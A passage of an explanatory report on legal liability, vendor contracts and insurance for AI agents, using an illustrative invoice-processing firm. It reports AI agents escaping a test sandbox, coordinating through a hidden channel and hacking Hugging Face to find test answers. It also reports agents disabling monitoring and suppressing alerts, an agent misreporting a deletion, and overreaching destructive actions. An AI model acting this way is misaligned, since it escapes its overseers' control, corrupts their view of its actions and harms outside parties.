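The duty to review outputs is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of buying an agent. Spending two minutes checking each of the 50,000 invoices would take a person about 1,670 hours a year, most of a full-time job. Treude considers the present allocation coherent for closely supervised tools but doubts that it suits agents that carry out many steps with little supervision. The contract's assumption that someone has checked the work becomes less realistic as the agent takes over more of it from the clerk.

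A fairer contract would divide losses according to who could have prevented them. The firm would bear losses caused by excessive permissions or unclear instructions. The vendor would bear losses caused by a model that failed at a job the vendor had advertised, within agreed limits. Some cases would still be difficult. For example, if an agent with broad permissions followed instructions hidden in an invoice, either the firm or the vendor could have prevented the loss.

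### Signs of movement

Vendors have accepted more risk before. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all offered paying customers some protection against intellectual property claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud now covers claims about both its training data and its models' output. As with training data, developers choose much of what makes an agent unreliable, and customers cannot inspect it.

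Published terms have not yet changed in the same way on agents' mistakes. ConductAtlas records that OpenAI added disclaimers for its financial products in September 2026. Microsoft revised its clause on responsible use of AI four times between May and November 2026, and described two of the changes as minor updates for clarity. In August it also added terms on customers' responsibility for testing and deploying its human consultants' work, which brings its consulting contract a little closer to its software contract. If a customer builds an agent from another company's template, Microsoft accepts no responsibility or liability "whatsoever" for the template.

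Large customers may negotiate better terms. Anthropic's terms can be changed if both sides sign, and buyers of business software often negotiate higher caps for particular risks. But companies rarely publish the contracts they sign, so the standard terms are a better guide to what a small firm will get than to what a bank will get. The illustrative firm would need a cap of ten times its annual fees to cover the 600,000 dollars, and a higher cap would help little without a warranty that the vendor could actually breach.

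Vendors' security promises are the ones that most resemble a human contractor's. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires the company's subcontractors to apply set safeguards to all people and systems that handle confidential data. OpenAI also promises its customers that it will follow stated security measures, and gives them an independent auditor's report once a year if they ask. An auditor can check such measures against a list. A promise about an agent's judgment is harder to write, but a vendor could promise a maximum error rate.

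Suppose the vendor promised that no more than one payment in 1,000 would go to the wrong account, and agreed to reimburse the firm for any beyond that. The promise would allow 50 wrong payments a year, worth 200,000 dollars. If the agent made 150, the vendor would owe the firm 400,000 dollars, provided the cap was high enough. The firm would still have to show that its own instructions did not cause the errors, so the contract should specify which logs count as evidence. It should also specify who pays when an outsider deceives the agent.

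Some vendors, especially in customer service, charge only for successful results, but waiving the fee for a failure does not reimburse the customer for the loss it causes. The illustrative firm pays 60,000 dollars a year, or 1.20 dollars an invoice. If the vendor charged only for correct payments, it would lose 180 dollars in fees on the 150 wrong ones, and the firm would still lose 600,000 dollars. Such pricing rewards a vendor for getting more invoices right, but gives it no more reason to prevent a wrong payment of 100,000 dollars than one of 100 dollars. A vendor that charged more but reimbursed part of each wrong payment would protect the firm better.

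Even a generous contract would bind only the firm and its vendor. A supplier that loses money because of the agent did not agree to the disclaimer or the cap, and whether it can make the firm or the vendor pay depends on the law.

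## Who answers in law when an agent causes harm

Suppose the illustrative firm's agent cannot match an invoice to an order. It gets into the supplier's ordering system without permission, misreads what it finds there, and emails twenty of the supplier's other customers to warn them about false invoices. The supplier loses $300,000 in orders. Nobody at the firm told the agent to do any of this.

The supplier wants to know who will compensate it, and the firm wants to know whether it can pass the loss to its vendor. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone committed a crime. The answers can differ, partly because most serious crimes require a person who meant to do wrong.

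The most common accident, a payment to the wrong account, is simpler to resolve. If an agent misdirects 4,000 dollars meant for a supplier, the firm normally still owes the supplier that amount. The supplier can claim it as an ordinary debt, without proving that anyone was careless. Liability law matters when an agent causes harm that no existing debt covers.

### What the law expects of a human agent

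Cheong and colleagues explain that in American law, a person becomes an agent when a principal shows that it wants the person to act for it, the person agrees, and the principal keeps a right of control. The principal then bears the consequences of anything the agent does within their authority, including mistakes and decisions the principal would not have made. If a clerk with authority to order paper for a firm orders 500 boxes instead of 50, the firm has to pay for 500.

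In return, the clerk owes the firm loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. If a manager asks the clerk to make a false entry in the accounts, the clerk has no duty to do so, but should tell the firm that the work has not been done.

The clerk is also personally liable to outsiders for wrongs such as fraud and negligence, even when acting within the job. If a clerk had broken into the ordering system and sent the twenty emails, the supplier could sue the clerk and try to make the firm pay as well. If an AI agent did the same, the supplier could not sue the agent.

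### How AI agents fail the four duties

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot meet any of these duties. They say an agent cannot meet the duty of loyalty because the developer and vendor shape its behaviour before the deployer gives it any instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models that gave shopping advice, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. If the invoice agent's vendor also sold a payment service, the agent could favour that service and the firm might never notice.

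Disclosure works only if an agent can accurately report what it has done. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Agents are also poor at estimating how much computing a job will need. Another study found that one model used up to 30 times as much computing on some runs of the same coding task as on others.

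The evidence on care includes an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. A court can judge a clerk's mistake by whether a competent clerk might have made it, but few competent clerks would make a mistake that serious. As for obedience, models miss more instructions as the number of constraints grows, and they sometimes follow unlawful instructions because outsiders can get around their safety training fairly easily.

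Researchers found many of these failures by looking for them, and the fraud figures show that human clerks also break all four duties. The duties protect the principal, so they have little to do with the supplier's claim. Even a loyal and obedient agent might have sent the same twenty emails while trying to protect its firm's money.

An AI agent's failures matter much more to the firm because it has only a capped claim against its vendor, whereas it could sue a disloyal clerk.

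### Whether the employer's rule fits

The supplier's best chance of holding an employer liable would be vicarious liability, which doesn't require the employer to be at fault. Cheong and colleagues argue that this rule fits AI agents badly because it depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. They give examples of how courts have decided this question.

| What the employee did | Was the employer liable? | Reason |
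|---|---|---|
| Lied to customers to make a sale | Yes | Talking to customers was part of the job |
| Slammed down trays while dealing with a complaint, injuring the customer | Yes | The employee lost their temper while doing assigned work |
| Came back drunk to a ship under repair and turned valves that flooded the dock | Yes | Such conduct by seamen was a foreseeable risk |
| Shot another driver in a rage while driving the company truck | No | The violence went beyond any reasonable idea of the job |

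To decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's conduct, courts ask whether the conduct was foreseeable and whether the employee was serving the employer or a private purpose. AI agents do not drink, lose their temper or run private errands, so Cheong and colleagues conclude that the test does not carry over to them.

The security researcher Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors. If using AI let the company escape that liability, it would have a reason to replace its writers even if the AI made more mistakes.

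The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Cheong and colleagues are mainly answering scholars who want to treat the AI's provider as the employer, while Schneier is writing about the organisation that uses the agent. Cheong and colleagues also accept the reasoning behind the rule, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. In the example, that is largely the firm, which gave the agent access to email and could have required a person to approve any message accusing someone of fraud.

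An agent's lack of private motives should also weaken the deployer's case. Courts ask about private motives in order to excuse employers whose employees were acting for personal reasons. An AI agent has no such reasons, so this excuse will rarely apply, and the twenty emails look much more like the salesperson's lies than like the shooting.

A deployer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Blycha and colleagues reply that the law asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions, so deployers ought to expect it. This argument is convincing for unauthorised access and false statements, which agents have already been responsible for, but less so for kinds of harm that no agent has yet caused.

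Vicarious liability also normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which software cannot do because it is not a person. A court could get around this technical obstacle by asking whether a clerk who did the same thing would have been liable. It could also treat the agent as a tool and its acts as the firm's own, which would make the question of scope much less important.

The firm might also avoid liability by arguing that the vendor was an independent contractor. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that a principal is not vicariously liable for an independent contractor, and that courts look at the contract and at who controlled the work. A firm that bought a finished invoice service might make this argument, but it would be hard to make if the firm had written the agent's instructions and set its permissions.

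The supplier could also claim that the firm was careless in selecting or supervising the agent. Negligent selection is like negligent hiring, and Gabison and Xian think it could apply to a firm that picks an AI agent without reasonable checks. If the agent then picks other agents to do parts of the work, they expect courts to treat that as supervision. The firm's 3,700 clean trials would help its defence, unless they covered only payments and the agent also had an email account. Nobody has established how much testing is enough, so a supplier would rather not have to prove carelessness.

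### What courts and lawmakers have said about deployers

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. The airline's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. According to Schneier, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." A British Columbia tribunal disagreed and held the airline just as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an invoice agent moves money.

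In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. The court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers and that people know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities." If other courts agree, warning users to check the output will do little to protect a company from claims by people its AI harms. Schneier estimates that about 10% of the summaries contain mistakes, or some 16,000 a second, though most do no damage. A Canadian musician whom a summary falsely identified as a sex offender is suing Google in Ontario.

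Both decisions treat what the AI wrote as the company's own statement. Neither depended on whether the AI was an employee, so they avoid most of the difficulties Cheong and colleagues raise. The twenty emails would fit this approach well, since the agent sent them from the firm's account and in its name.

California has put part of the same idea into a statute, Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. In the example, this covers the developer, a consultant who fine-tuned the model, and the firm. Under the statute, "it shall not be a defense" that the AI caused the harm autonomously (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

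The statute only removes a defence. The supplier would still have to show that the defendant owed it a duty or broke some other rule, and that this caused its loss. A developer could still argue that its model worked properly and that the firm gave it reckless permissions.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story," which suggests that a firm will need records of who authorised a task and within what limits.

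Ferguson has generally been reluctant to regulate AI. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later dropped that order. Even so, a chairman's remarks do not bind a court. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so an investigation of the firm would not necessarily get the supplier its $300,000.

### Claims against vendors and developers

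An outsider may want to sue the vendor too, especially if the deployer has little money. *Mobley v. Workday* suggests one way. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. In July 2024, as Blycha and colleagues note, a federal court in California allowed a claim to go forward that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The objections to treating software as an agent do not apply to that claim, because the agent in it was Workday itself, a company that can owe duties and has assets.

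The court let the claim against Workday go ahead but did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone. Its ruling rested on employment discrimination law, which expressly covers an employer's agents. A supplier suing an invoice vendor would have to persuade a court to extend that reasoning to a different kind of claim.

Product liability is another possibility. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States, anyone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in the supply chain. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. Liability is usually strict, so the maker pays even if it was careful, but someone harmed by a service normally has to prove negligence.

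Software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian suggest that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, and that negligence may then suit them better. Oddly, victims would then find it harder to recover from a vendor the more its product worked like an employee. Other scholars prefer strict liability, because users usually cannot find or correct a model's defects. Vendors object that they cannot predict how customers will use an agent and so cannot price the risk. American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial losses, so these claims would not cover many of the losses an invoice agent could cause.

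The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses.

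| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless someone uses the data for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss, such as lost orders or a misdirected payment | No |

If a defective agent deletes a person's family photos, that person can claim the cost of restoring them. The illustrative firm cannot claim for 150 wrong payments, nor can the supplier claim for its lost orders, though national law may still give them other claims.

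The directive makes proof easier for people whose losses it covers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's good behaviour on the day of sale rules out a defect.

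The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would help the supplier in the example, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

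In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had run the tests without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, according to a later court complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also states that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect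 on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company broke California's computer crime law. That law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil suits over unlawful business practices. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

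LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI, and the agents it builds, from accessing computers without authorisation. It is not asking for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, says in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) that the law needs ways to "tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, is not a party. The case therefore tests whether a developer answers for its agents, but not whether a victim can recover its losses.

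OpenAI called the intrusion "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit." Section 1714.46 should prevent the company from arguing simply that the agents acted on their own. The harder issue is the word "knowingly". Lotz reports that the complaint alleges both that the agents themselves knowingly accessed the servers and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means suspecting the truth and avoiding finding out.

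The allegation about employees is the safer one for LASST. Courts routinely attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but to do the same for software they would have to decide that software can know something. Willful blindness requires only evidence about people, such as warnings that staff received before July and chose not to investigate.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may have more of this evidence because he served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he filed a separate suit for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.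 Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Saying that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence to a claim about safeguards, and it may even help the state, because a known problem is easier to foresee.

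California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation, the penalties for that attack would total $3.5 million. Either amount would be minor for OpenAI. The state is also seeking remedies that could cost far more, including restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order to change the company's practices.

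Both suits were pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling in either. A decision would not settle how to divide a loss between the illustrative firm and its vendor, because the company in these suits was testing its own agents, with their safeguards removed, and so was developer, vendor and deployer at once.

### Crimes that require intent

If a clerk had broken into the supplier's ordering system, a prosecutor could have charged the clerk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law. The Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. A court might also attribute the clerk's intention to the firm.

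When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, there may be no defendant who intended the break-in. The agent cannot be a defendant, and its principal may have intended only for it to check an invoice. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing in autumn 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Ohm agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators, but he testified that criminal and civil hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to what agents do.

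The gap is awkward because an agent's record can closely resemble evidence of intent. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would harm a real person, and then attacked. The same words in a clerk's diary would probably convince a jury of intent. From an AI agent, they show only that the deployer should have supervised it more closely, which may make the deployer negligent but not guilty of hacking.

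Using an agent does not protect people who deliberately commit crimes through it. If a firm's manager told an agent to get into a supplier's system by any means, the manager intended the access. A manager who only promised the team running the agent a bonus for clearing every disputed invoice, and asked no questions, would be harder to convict.

Willful blindness may narrow the gap as incidents accumulate. A company that has lost control of its agents 80 times has reason to expect another escape. But criminal courts may distinguish between expecting that some agent will eventually escape and knowing that a specific agent is about to enter a specific company's servers.

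Lawmakers could make it an offence to run agents recklessly, so that a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone ignored a serious and known risk. They would need to define the risk carefully, so that a small business that followed its vendor's instructions would not face prosecution because its agent once opened the wrong database.

Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). A deployer therefore should not assume that courts will hold the developer liable for losses an agent causes.

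### Harm that liability does not reach

Even clear rules would leave some victims without compensation, because someone who cannot identify an agent's owner has nobody to sue. The owner may have used false details, or the agent may have kept running after its owner lost track of it. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. If an agent could do that and pay for its own computing, switching off the original would not stop the copies, and their customer accounts might not lead back to a person.

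A court could still hold whoever released such an agent responsible, if the victim could find them. But neither a registry nor the A-corp would help a supplier cheated by an unregistered agent whose creator took care to stay hidden.

In other cases, the victim knows every company involved but not which of them caused the harm. Suppose the example firm's agent begins paying forged invoices. The cause could be poisoned training data, the developer's training methods, an update from the vendor, a consultant's fine-tuning or the firm's own instructions. A civil claimant normally has to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If the evidence makes the five causes equally likely, each has a probability of 20%, so a claim against any one party fails even though one of them must be responsible.

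This hurts the firm more than outsiders, because a supplier that can hold the deployer liable does not need to know which part of the agent failed, while the firm does if it wants to recover the money from its vendor or consultant. Cheong and colleagues add that without internal logs, the same harmful output could result from insufficient testing, a knowingly taken risk, or a restriction the developer added to prevent something worse. Logs may also fail when they are most needed. Boone reports that OpenAI discovered in autumn 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

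Cheong and colleagues suggest making the better-informed party bear the uncertainty. A court could presume that the vendor's update caused the false payments unless the vendor produced records showing otherwise. This would give vendors a reason to keep good records, though it would sometimes make a vendor pay for a mistake in the firm's instructions. Strict liability for defined kinds of harm would avoid some of the argument. Blycha and colleagues warn that many deployers would stop using agents if they faced strict liability that they had no practical way to manage or insure against.

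Finally, a defendant may be easy to identify and clearly liable but unable to pay. Suppose a small company with $100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm. If the harm occurs, the victims recover at most 5% of their losses, and the company goes bankrupt.

The limit on what the company can lose also weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costing 20,000 dollars a year would halve the risk, preventing an average of 100,000 dollars of harm a year. Because the company can lose only the 100,000 dollars it has, the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by just 5,000 dollars a year. An owner who thought only about money would not buy it. Stricter liability would not change this, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

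## Insurance and bonds for the acts of agents

An insurer could pay for the 2 million dollars of harm that the small company cannot. It would have to charge at least 200,000 dollars a year, or about half that if the company bought the 20,000-dollar safeguard, so the company would have a reason to buy the safeguard. But the company would not buy insurance unless a law or a large customer required it, because the premium is more than everything the company can lose.

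In the illustrative firm's case, 150 wrong payments would cost 600,000 dollars, and a capped vendor contract would leave the firm with at least 540,000 dollars of that loss. An insurer pays whether or not the vendor broke a promise, as long as the loss fits the wording of the policy. Insurers wrote most of that wording with human wrongdoers in mind.

### Why a fidelity bond does not cover an agent

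Outside the financial sector, insurers call fidelity bonds crime insurance, according to Beazley's *Fidelity and Crime*. For example, Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company's *Government Crime Policy Declarations*, which the town of Canton, Connecticut, has posted online, insured the town from 2021 to 2024 for up to $500,000 of employee theft per occurrence, with a $5,000 deductible.

The policy defines theft as "the unlawful taking of property to the deprivation of the Insured". Hunton's *Mitigating Risk Through Employee Theft Coverage* quotes the same definition from a commercial policy. An employee must be a "natural person" who works under the town's direction for a salary, wages or commissions. Temporary and leased workers, such as a clerk from a staffing agency, can also count, but other agents and independent contractors do not.

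An insurer would not need to decide whether an AI agent can be dishonest to deny a claim, because the agent is not a natural person and earns no wages. The claim would fail even if the insurer did consider dishonesty, because the law attributes an agent's acts to its owner, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes, and a firm cannot steal from itself. The Social Security Administration (2014) describes stricter cover that applies only if the employee gains financially or passes the gain to someone else. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Financial institution crime insurance claims experience from the US* reports a dispute over whether executives had shown "manifest intent" to obtain such a gain.

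The policy does cover employees who use an agent to steal. If the accounts manager tells the agent to pay a cousin's false invoices, the thief is a natural person on the payroll. The insurer pays even if nobody can identify the employee, but the firm would have to show that an employee, rather than faulty software, caused the payments.

The narrow definition of an employee might help the firm when an outsider deceives its agent. The standard form also covers computer fraud, including a fraudulent entry of data into the policyholder's system that causes a payment. An invoice with hidden instructions arguably counts as such an entry. The form excludes losses that occur because an "employee" acted on a fraudulent instruction, which rules out many cases in which a fraudster fools a clerk. Read literally, this exclusion does not apply to software. An insurer could reply that another exclusion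 covers money handed over in a purchase, and that the firm had let anyone send invoices to its mailbox. Getting the insurer's position in writing before a loss would be safer than relying on this argument afterwards.

Some crime policies include separate cover for deception, but the limits are often low. Canton's limit was $15,000, less than the total of four of the illustrative firm's invoices. The broker Lion Specialty's newsletter *Your Crime insurance requires a human criminal to trigger a covered loss* mentions limits of $250,000 to $1 million. It points out that insurers set these limits for one-off frauds, whereas AI can produce hundreds of convincing requests at once.

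If the agent misreads an account number, a crime policy pays nothing, because no one has committed theft or fraud. The policy would not have covered a clerk's honest mistake either, so the firm is no worse off in this case than before.

### Cyber, professional and general liability policies

Other policies cover some of what an agent might do, though each was designed around a different kind of accident.

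| Loss | Policy the firm would turn to | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks suppliers' bank details | Cyber | The agent had permission to be in the system |
| The agent's faulty work for a client leads to a claim | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | The insurer may have excluded AI |
| A supplier sues over twenty false emails | General liability | The insurer may have excluded generative AI |
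| The agent pays the wrong account by mistake | Possibly none | No theft, no intruder and no claim by an outsider |

Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains why cyber insurance might not cover a loss caused by an AI agent. A company might let an agent into its network to find and repair weaknesses, only for the agent to exploit one, move through connected systems and expose sensitive data. Cyber insurance exists for this kind of loss, but no hacker broke in, so whether the insurer pays may depend on how the policy defines "unauthorized access" or a "security failure".

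A vendor may have its own errors and omissions insurance, which the law firm Fenwick says could pay for liability caused by software errors. This makes the vendor more likely to be able to pay what it owes its customer, but does not raise the cap on that amount.

Many of these policies do not mention AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers have therefore ended up covering AI losses they did not price, which lawyers call "silent AI". The same thing happened with hacking about twenty years ago, and insurers responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling cyber insurance separately. A policy that does not mention AI can favour the policyholder, but the firm only finds out whether it is covered after a loss, when the insurer has most reason to read the policy narrowly.

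### The new exclusions

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists the coverage each one removes.

| Form | What it removes when the loss arises from generative AI |
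|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate policies for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury coverage includes libel, so it is the part of the policy that might pay for the twenty emails. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes coverage for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An invoice agent built on a language model meets this definition even if its job is to release payments, because the definition depends on what the system can do. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* adds that "arising out of" is broad, and that the AI need not be the only cause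 of the loss. The exclusion might therefore apply even if an employee had read and approved the emails.

Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. The exclusion rules out claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. If the illustrative firm's shareholders sued its directors for supervising the agent badly, Berkley could refuse to pay. AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also drafted restrictions, according to Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions*.

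It is unclear how many policies contain the ISO exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when he was interviewed in July for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies. A founder of Testudo, a start-up, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that the exclusions remove.

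John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) also reports his remark that there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. The objection is a good one, even though brokers have an interest in the policies they sell paying out. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to forge an invoice, the firm's agent matches it to an order, and a manager approves the payment. This is an old fraud that would have worked on a clerk, but a broad exclusion could leave the firm uninsured because AI was involved in two of the steps. Lam answers that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover such firms at all.

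Cyber insurers began reviewing their terms after agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, name MSIG, QBE and Beazley among these insurers. Life Insurance International reports that the Financial Times saw draft terms from Beazley and QBE that would limit payouts for specified AI losses to about 10% of the policy's value. Beazley said it had not added the terms to any active policy, and QBE said it still fully covers conventional cyber incidents triggered by AI.

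### Dedicated AI policies

Some insurers sell the AI coverage that others are removing. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the fullest survey of the market, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in 53% of cases, were silent in 28% and excluded it in 20%. The survey relied largely on marketing material rather than signed policies, so 53% is an upper limit.

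| Product | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A vendor's guarantee to its customers of how well its AI performs | A limit on each guarantee, and regular reporting |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | Up to 25 million dollars |
| AIUC | Liability for agent failures such as false output and leaked data | Up to 50 million dollars, tied to an audit |
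| Testudo | Outsiders' claims over AI errors, defamation, injury and leaked data | Does not insure companies that sell AI |

A liability policy pays when someone else has a claim against the policyholder, so Testudo's policy would suit the supplier's claim over the emails better than the firm's own 150 wrong payments. Munich Re's arrangement comes closest to covering the wrong payments. If a vendor promised that no more than one payment in 1,000 would be wrong, Munich Re could insure that promise, and the firm would not have to worry whether the vendor could afford to keep it.

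The number of insurance products covering an AI risk does not always match how often that risk causes incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although seven products claim to cover it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

### Certification as a condition of cover

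An insurer that will have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to examine the agent first. Ordinary policies, however, require little examination. Allmerica's policy, for example, gives the insurer the right to inspect Canton's operations at any time, but states that the insurer has no duty to do so and does not make safety inspections.

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that combines inspection with insurance. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, an agent standard with more than 50 requirements, according to Zeltser. The requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited as an auditor, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman,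 the first accredited firm, collects the evidence for its audits, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

*AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, estimates that certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months. If a vendor replaced the illustrative firm's model the day after a test, the new model could handle 12,500 invoices, worth a total of $50 million, before it was tested.

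Rune Kvist, who co-founded AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that certified agents could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. The vendor ElevenLabs has obtained insurance for its voice agents based on its certificate. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* says the insurance covers cases in which an agent gives customers wrong information.

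AIUC has no equivalent of the millions of crash records that car insurers use to work out what airbags are worth. It had been selling cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues surveyed the market. None of the dedicated products had published its losses, so outsiders cannot check whether certified agents cause fewer losses. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests and arranges the insurance. It is a managing agent that sells policies backed by other insurers, and they bear most of the cost if the tests are too lenient, so AIUC has less incentive to test honestly than an insurer risking its own money would.

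### How an insurer sets a price

The basic formula for a premium is

premium = expected number of losses × expected size of each loss + loading.

The loading pays for administration, profit and the money an insurer must keep ready for bad years. If the illustrative firm's losses averaged 60,000 dollars a year, a loading of 40% would make its premium 84,000 dollars.

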